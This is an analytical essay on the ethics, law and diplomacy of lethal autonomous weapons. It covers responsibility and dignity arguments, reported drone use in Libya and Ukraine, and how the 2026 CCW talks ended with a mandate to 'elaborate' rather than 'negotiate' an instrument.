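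The usual reply is that a commander can be guilty of a crime without having foreseen a particular death. Knowingly releasing a weapon that cannot recognise surrender among people who may surrender is much like firing unguided rockets into a town. Lawyers also cite command responsibility, which makes superiors answerable for crimes that they should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. This doctrine is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a machine cannot have criminal intent. State responsibility avoids this problem because a state answers for what its armed forces do and owes reparation for unlawful damage, whatever any individual intended.

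A gap in responsibility remains when everyone took proper care and the weapon still killed the wrong people. Nobody would go to prison, just as nobody does when a well-maintained missile goes astray. Sparrow could answer that the missile malfunctioned, while the autonomous weapon chose its target, as its makers built it to do. This difference is real, but it seems a better reason to change the rules on liability than to ban the weapon. In an op-ed summarised in the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026), the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz proposes enforceable obligations for states that deploy unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that develop them.

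Enforcing better rules would still require evidence. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which would make violations harder to prove.

### Dignity and public conscience

Peter Asaro, another founder of ICRAC, argued in 2012 that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified in that particular case. Heyns also objected to letting machines decide who dies, even when the killing would be lawful. At the 2015 CCW meeting, as Welsh reports, the philosopher Patrick Lin suggested that such killings violate a right to dignity that may be more fundamental than the right to life. The ICRC is concerned that software attacks whatever matches a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target.

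Critics ask why bombing people respects their dignity any more than killing them with an autonomous weapon does. Artillery crews fire at map coordinates without knowing who is there, and some soldiers kill out of hatred. Asaro's side can answer that the gunner at least has to decide that there is a reason to fire at that place and time, and can refuse. But the commander who launches an autonomous weapon makes a decision too. How much that decision matters depends on how much the commander knows about the people who will die, so the dispute comes back to meaningful human control.

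The dignity objection is the only one here that would still apply to a perfectly accurate machine. It is strongest against weapons that select people by their appearance and much weaker against a weapon that targets radars, even though the radar's crew may also die. It is therefore a better argument for the ICRC's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people than for a ban on all autonomous weapons.

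Campaigners cite the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899, as a legal basis for the objection. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether it can outlaw a weapon by itself or only help interpret other rules. Public conscience is also hard to measure. At the 2015 meeting, the political scientist Michael Horowitz presented polls from the United States and India in which approval of autonomous weapons depended a good deal on what the question said the weapons would do.

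### Jamming, speed and arms races

Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and pilots in Ukraine have become prime targets. Both armies have responded with software that steers a drone through its final approach after a pilot has picked the target. Until the summer of 2026 neither side had used machine vision at scale for anything more, according to the exiled Russian news site Meduza, in *NYT* (2026). Some pilots avoid jamming by using fibre-optic cable instead of radio. Jamming is therefore a good reason to automate the final approach, but a weaker reason to let the weapon choose its target. The need to let it choose is greater in long-range attacks on vehicles that may have moved since launch.

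Speed matters most in defence, where a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. In attack, the advantage lasts only while the enemy is slower. If both sides automate, neither gains an advantage and both have less time to think. Small Wars Journal warns that automated forces could escalate a conflict before anyone can intervene, in a battlefield "flash crash" like the sudden market falls that trading software can cause. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, that human control weakens as armies find and attack targets faster.

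Each government might be safer if none automated its weapons, but each fears being the only one to hold back. Supporters of a treaty see this dilemma as a reason to have one, while opponents expect it would lead governments to cheat.

### Verification and the blinding-laser ban

A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than a limit on missile silos, because inspectors can count silos but cannot tell what software a drone will run tomorrow. The Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, can fly under manual control or steer itself. In an interview reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn said that one used autonomously "will look exactly like" one used manually. Export controls offer little help. Investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars, in several types of Russian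 weapon. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but resellers offer it widely.

Wreckage can provide some evidence of autonomy. A drone with a camera and a computer but no antenna or cable has no obvious way to take orders from a pilot. Ukrainian investigators noticed this about a Russian drone in 2026 and then read the target categories in its code. The Russians had not encrypted the code, but a government that wanted to hide a breach presumably would. Large factories and stockpiles would be easier to find than a change of software.

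Supporters reply that the 1995 ban on blinding lasers has largely held without inspections. It prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, but lets armies use lasers to measure distance and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blind someone. The United States and China had both developed blinding weapons but eventually joined. So a treaty can forbid one use of a technology and allow the rest, and states may comply to avoid the stigma of a breach.

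But blinding lasers were easy to give up because armies had other ways of doing the same job. They have far fewer alternatives to a drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio. The laser ban also depends on what a weapon's designers intended, a test the GGE considered but did not adopt for autonomous weapons.

Rivals might well cheat on a total ban, so Small Wars Journal recommends international standards on testing and accountability instead. But rivals could ignore those standards just as easily, and compliance would be at least as hard to check.

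### Reported use in Libya and Ukraine

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's government had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said they used remotely operated combat drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", which were programmed to be able to attack without a data link. It did not state that these systems had chosen their own targets or that anyone had died as a result. Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical, and pointed out that missiles and howitzers were also used in the fighting, so it was hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Stop Killer Robots went further than Kallenborn in *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, and took the report to show that armies were already using autonomous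 weapons.

The claim about Bakhmut comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian company Aero Center, which makes and sells drones. He told New Scientist in June 2026 that about two years earlier ten quadcopters had flown to the front line, switched to a "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever they found in a set area. According to InternetUA's account of the test (2026), piloted drones sent afterwards showed "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, which led to the conclusion that the swarm had killed them. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and a Ukrainian commander said that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. That part of the front was heavily contested, so another weapon could have killed the soldiers. Even so, the Asser Institute presented the killings by the swarm as fact in November.

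An attack in Zaporizhzhia provides more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station there and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators told Kramer that its operators had sent it to that station and that it had then picked its exact target, most likely propane tanks, by itself. It was flying with about five others, none of which transmitted a radio signal. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

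Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. But the photographs show modules from two other drones, and Meduza points out that the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The interpretation of the code comes only from the Ukrainian side. In late August, the Norwegian wire report *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»* (Digi.no, 2026) still said that nobody had confirmed the existence of a weapon that selects and attacks people without human involvement.

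If the Ukrainian account is right, the software was aiming at a petrol station's tanks and failed to get around a building. It does not seem to have mistaken civilians for soldiers. People had chosen the station, which is normally a civilian object. The drone might fall outside the GGE's 2026 definition, because Russia could argue that the tanks at one particular station were a specific group of targets chosen by people.

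AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and in the war with Iran is a separate matter because people kept the final decision to attack. Lavender, an Israeli system, generated lists of people to target in Gaza. Gault cites reporting that the army did not vet these lists thoroughly, while the army has said analysts had to check each target independently. Gisel observes that people tend to trust such systems, especially when tired and in a hurry. A treaty that covers only autonomous weapons would not apply to Lavender.

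Campaigners first argued for a preemptive ban, and even incomplete evidence that the weapons have been used changes that case. Governments can no longer dismiss them as science fiction, as the Russian ambassador did in 2017, but they would also have more to give up under a ban. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in 2026 that Ukraine was testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets, and Ukraine is unlikely to stop while Russia does the same. The landmine treaty is now a closer precedent than the laser ban, since armies had used mines for decades before most states renounced them. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 five European states near Russia decided to leave it.

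The war in Ukraine also shows where new rules would make a difference. Attacking a civilian petrol station is already illegal, whether a person or a machine chooses the target. Sending a swarm of autonomous weapons to kill everyone in a field might be lawful today if only enemy soldiers were there, but the ICRC's proposed ban on using such weapons against people would forbid it.

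## Why have the UN talks produced no treaty?

In the early years of the talks, the CCW's consensus rule mattered less because the governments that wanted new law had not decided what it should prohibit. By November 2026 most of them had agreed on an outline and wanted a deadline, but Russia and the United States would not accept a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

### From informal meetings to the 2023 mandate

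The informal meetings of 2014 to 2016 could not make decisions. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties had asked the chair to convene experts "to discuss the questions" that the technology raised. In December 2016, the CCW's Fifth Review Conference created the GGE, which could make recommendations if no state objected.

In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States objected. The group did agree on a list of guiding principles, which had grown to eleven by the time the CCW parties endorsed it in November 2019. Governments accepted that international humanitarian law applies fully to lethal autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for using them, and that states should guard against hacking and theft by terrorists. The principles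 didn't require any state to give up a weapon, and they left open how much control a person needs to have.

Campaigners hoped that the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, would open treaty negotiations. Earlier that month the United States had proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead, and Russia and India also resisted a treaty. The conference gave the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) ten more days of meetings. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will lists the rival papers that governments submitted in 2022. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States proposed "principles and good practices", while ten other states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, proposed a roadmap to a new protocol.

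In November 2023 the parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Both sides could accept this wording because supporters of a treaty could treat the elements as its first draft and opponents could treat them as guidelines. This allowed detailed work to begin but postponed the main dispute for three years.

### The two-tier approach

In 2015 the ICRC had not asked for a ban, but in May 2021 it recommended new binding rules in two tiers. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and any use of autonomous weapons against people. The second would limit what all other autonomous weapons may target, how long and over how wide an area they may operate, and whether they may be used where civilians are present, and would require that a person can supervise them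 and switch them off.

A munition that searches for radars would fall in the second tier. An army could keep it, but could launch it only where there were no civilians, and only over a limited area and for a limited time. Someone would also have to be able to intervene. If the munition's software searched for soldiers instead, it would be illegal everywhere.

The two-tier approach became popular partly because governments could choose what the first tier would prohibit. In a July 2022 paper, France, Germany and five other European states proposed ruling out weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Hardly any general would want such a weapon, so that prohibition would restrict armed forces very little. The ICRC's prohibition on targeting people would restrict them much more, and many states that support two tiers have not accepted it.

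### What the military powers want

American policy rests on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. Designers must allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The Pentagon gives "appropriate" no fixed meaning because it thinks the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again, after tests under realistic conditions, before fielding. Weapons that defend bases and ships under human supervision are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive it in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not prohibit any class of autonomous weapon, and an administration can rewrite it without consulting another country.

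Russia rejects any new law. At the September 2026 preparatory meeting, its delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for preventive restrictions and said lethal autonomous weapons already offered big advantages, including for compliance with international humanitarian law, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia also called it counterproductive to discuss the subject anywhere but the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where it has a veto.

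China's position is less clear. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper it defined "unacceptable" weapons as those with all five of these features: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any stage, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn to exceed what people expect of them. A weapon with an off switch would fall outside this definition, so China could ban every weapon that meets it and still keep almost every weapon that armies are likely to build. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", a condition that requires countries to agree on a definition and scope first. This allows China to favour a treaty in principle while deciding for itself when negotiations should begin.

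Israel considers existing law sufficient and argues that autonomy can make attacks more precise. India has called a binding instrument premature. It voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but was not among the five states that voted no in October 2026.

Some accounts describe France and Germany as opponents of a treaty and others describe them as supporters, partly because their position has changed. In 2017 they proposed a political declaration. In September 2025 Brazil delivered its *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* on behalf of 39 CCW parties, including France and Germany, and three observer states. According to Stop Killer Robots, these states said they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the GGE's draft. Both countries also backed a working paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland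 (2025) submitted two months later. The call for "an instrument" was weaker than a demand for a treaty, but it put France and Germany among the states that wanted to negotiate.

Britain signed neither document, as Article 36 complained in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. The Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty told Parliament that the CCW's conclusions would have the most meaningful impact because the forum is inclusive, has expertise and works by consensus (Doughty (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons*). At the preparatory meeting in 2026, Britain "warmly" welcomed the GGE's report and asked for a new mandate with broad support, but did not call for negotiations. It has been less hostile to a treaty than Russia, but has given priority to keeping every major power in the talks.

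### Voluntary rules

The main alternative to a treaty is a Political Declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. Governments that endorse it promise to review weapons for legality, test systems thoroughly, train the people who use them and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. Some supporters of a treaty, such as Austria, also endorsed the declaration, since it does not rule out binding law.

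Such declarations are quick to make and easy to revise. They also allow governments to address military AI that no treaty on autonomous weapons would cover, including software that recommends targets. But the promises are general, and no state can hold another to them. Dropping legal force has not reliably won the major powers' support, either. China and the United States supported the call to action in The Hague, but China declined to endorse the text of the Seoul summit in 2024. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

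### Pressure from outside Geneva

Supporters of a treaty meanwhile turned to forums where no state had a veto. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a legally binding instrument in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) made the same call that September, as did West African states in Freetown in April 2024. Many of these countries do not belong to the CCW or cannot easily send experts to Geneva. Later that April, 144 states attended a conference in Vienna, which produced a summary by the Austrian chair but no negotiated commitments.

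In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. In March 2026 the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told ThePrint that states would realistically miss that deadline. That September, a forum in New York co-sponsored by six governments still called for negotiations to start in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026).

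The General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, although it cannot bind states to a treaty. Since 2023 Austria and its partners have put one forward each year. These are the votes in the First Committee, which handles disarmament:

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York |
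| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the GGE's elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

Support has not grown since 2023, but the same large majority has voted for resolutions that make steadily stronger requests. The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but against those of 2025 and 2026. Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined it in voting no on 29 October 2026, while China abstained.

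The 163 states that voted for the resolution may not all want a treaty, because it mentioned only "an instrument". Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, says 130 states have signalled support for one (Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Even 98 is a large number for a body with 128 parties.

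### The GGE's text of September 2026

The report that the GGE adopted on 4 September defines LAWS and also sets out measures for states, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). States should operate LAWS under responsible human command and control, place suitable limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and be able to deactivate them where feasible. They should also counter bias in data and operators' tendency to trust machines too much.

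In den Bosch called the result "monumental". Austria told the preparatory meeting that it was "quite below our expectations", because a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had been removed. The ICRC objected that the text mostly restates general principles of IHL. It noted that the final version omitted a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons, despite wide support for one. The GGE also did not agree to prohibit weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch (2026) nevertheless urged states to adopt the draft and leave such improvements to negotiations, an approach that made sense only if negotiations followed.

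### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several proposals for what the GGE should do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, suggested two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States wanted a non-binding document, which governments could apply at once, without ratification, and revise as technology changed. It argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

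| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the 2026 conference in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure, and it could not formally review how the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) was working. Procedural problems had also disrupted the CCW a year earlier, when the parties' annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate (Reaching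 Critical Will).

Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the closed meetings, based partly on what delegates said in the corridors. A clear majority supported Schialer's two-year plan early in the week. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday delegates discussed a "framework protocol", which few seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.

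At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Treaty supporters had already given up any assurance that the result would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, the draft had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

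The verb in a UN mandate matters less than whether the mandate calls for a treaty and whether states can vote. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee, on Russia's initiative, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. The committee could vote if consensus failed, and it produced a binding treaty five years later. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons must work out, by consensus, an instrument that specifies how international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should implement it, and consider whether the law needs developing. Its report must also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

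The GGE will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and for ten days in 2028. Its mandate is an advance on the 2023 one, which let the group produce only elements. But the group has twenty days for this harder task, down from thirty for the earlier one, and Russia or the United States can still refuse a binding result.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that people might see the glass as half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, also called it a significant step forward (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The ICRC thought states had missed an opportunity. The hopeful view has some basis, since a binding protocol remains one of the possible results. But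 for one to emerge in 2028, at least two governments would have to accept what they refused in 2026, and the mandate gives them no new reason to.

### A treaty made elsewhere

Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, asked frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard", in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). Løvold reached the same conclusion. The UN General Assembly is one possible route. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013, a few days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the text at a UN conference. Willing states could also organise negotiations themselves, as they did for landmines.

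In May 1996 the CCW parties tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada hosted a meeting of states that wanted a ban, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to sign a treaty in December 1997. Austria drafted a text, and governments negotiated the final version in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single state could block it. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, but did not get them and did not sign. In December 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

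More than 160 states eventually joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Legal trade in the mines almost stopped, and many manufacturers closed their production lines. The treaty influenced some governments that did not join. The United States largely stopped using the mines and for years kept its policy close to the treaty's terms, though it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has used the mines in Ukraine on a huge scale.

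A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated outside the CCW would probably cover fewer of the producing countries at first than the landmine ban did. Many of the countries that made landmines joined that ban, but the United States, China, Russia and Israel all make weapons with autonomous functions and would probably stay out. 日本時事新聞 points out that Japan could then be bound by rules that did not apply to its neighbours. Staying in the CCW would not solve this problem, because a protocol binds only the states that join it. In May 2026, 111 of the CCW's 128 parties had joined its blinding-laser protocol. The major powers can veto a protocol's text in the CCW, but they are not obliged to join the protocol if it is adopted.

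The recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty are a more serious warning. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left because they feared an attack by Russia, and their departures took effect six months after they gave notice. A treaty on autonomous weapons could lose members near Russia in the same way. Its drafters could reduce that risk by letting armies keep autonomous weapons that attack tanks and aircraft, as the ICRC proposes. But to eliminate the risk, they would have to give up the ban on targeting people, because these countries want mines to stop infantry.

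Finland nevertheless joined the 2025 call for negotiations, though the other four did not. France and Germany also joined, and their support would give a treaty more practical effect because of their arms industries. All three asked for negotiations inside the CCW and have not decided whether they would join Austria or Brazil in negotiating outside it.
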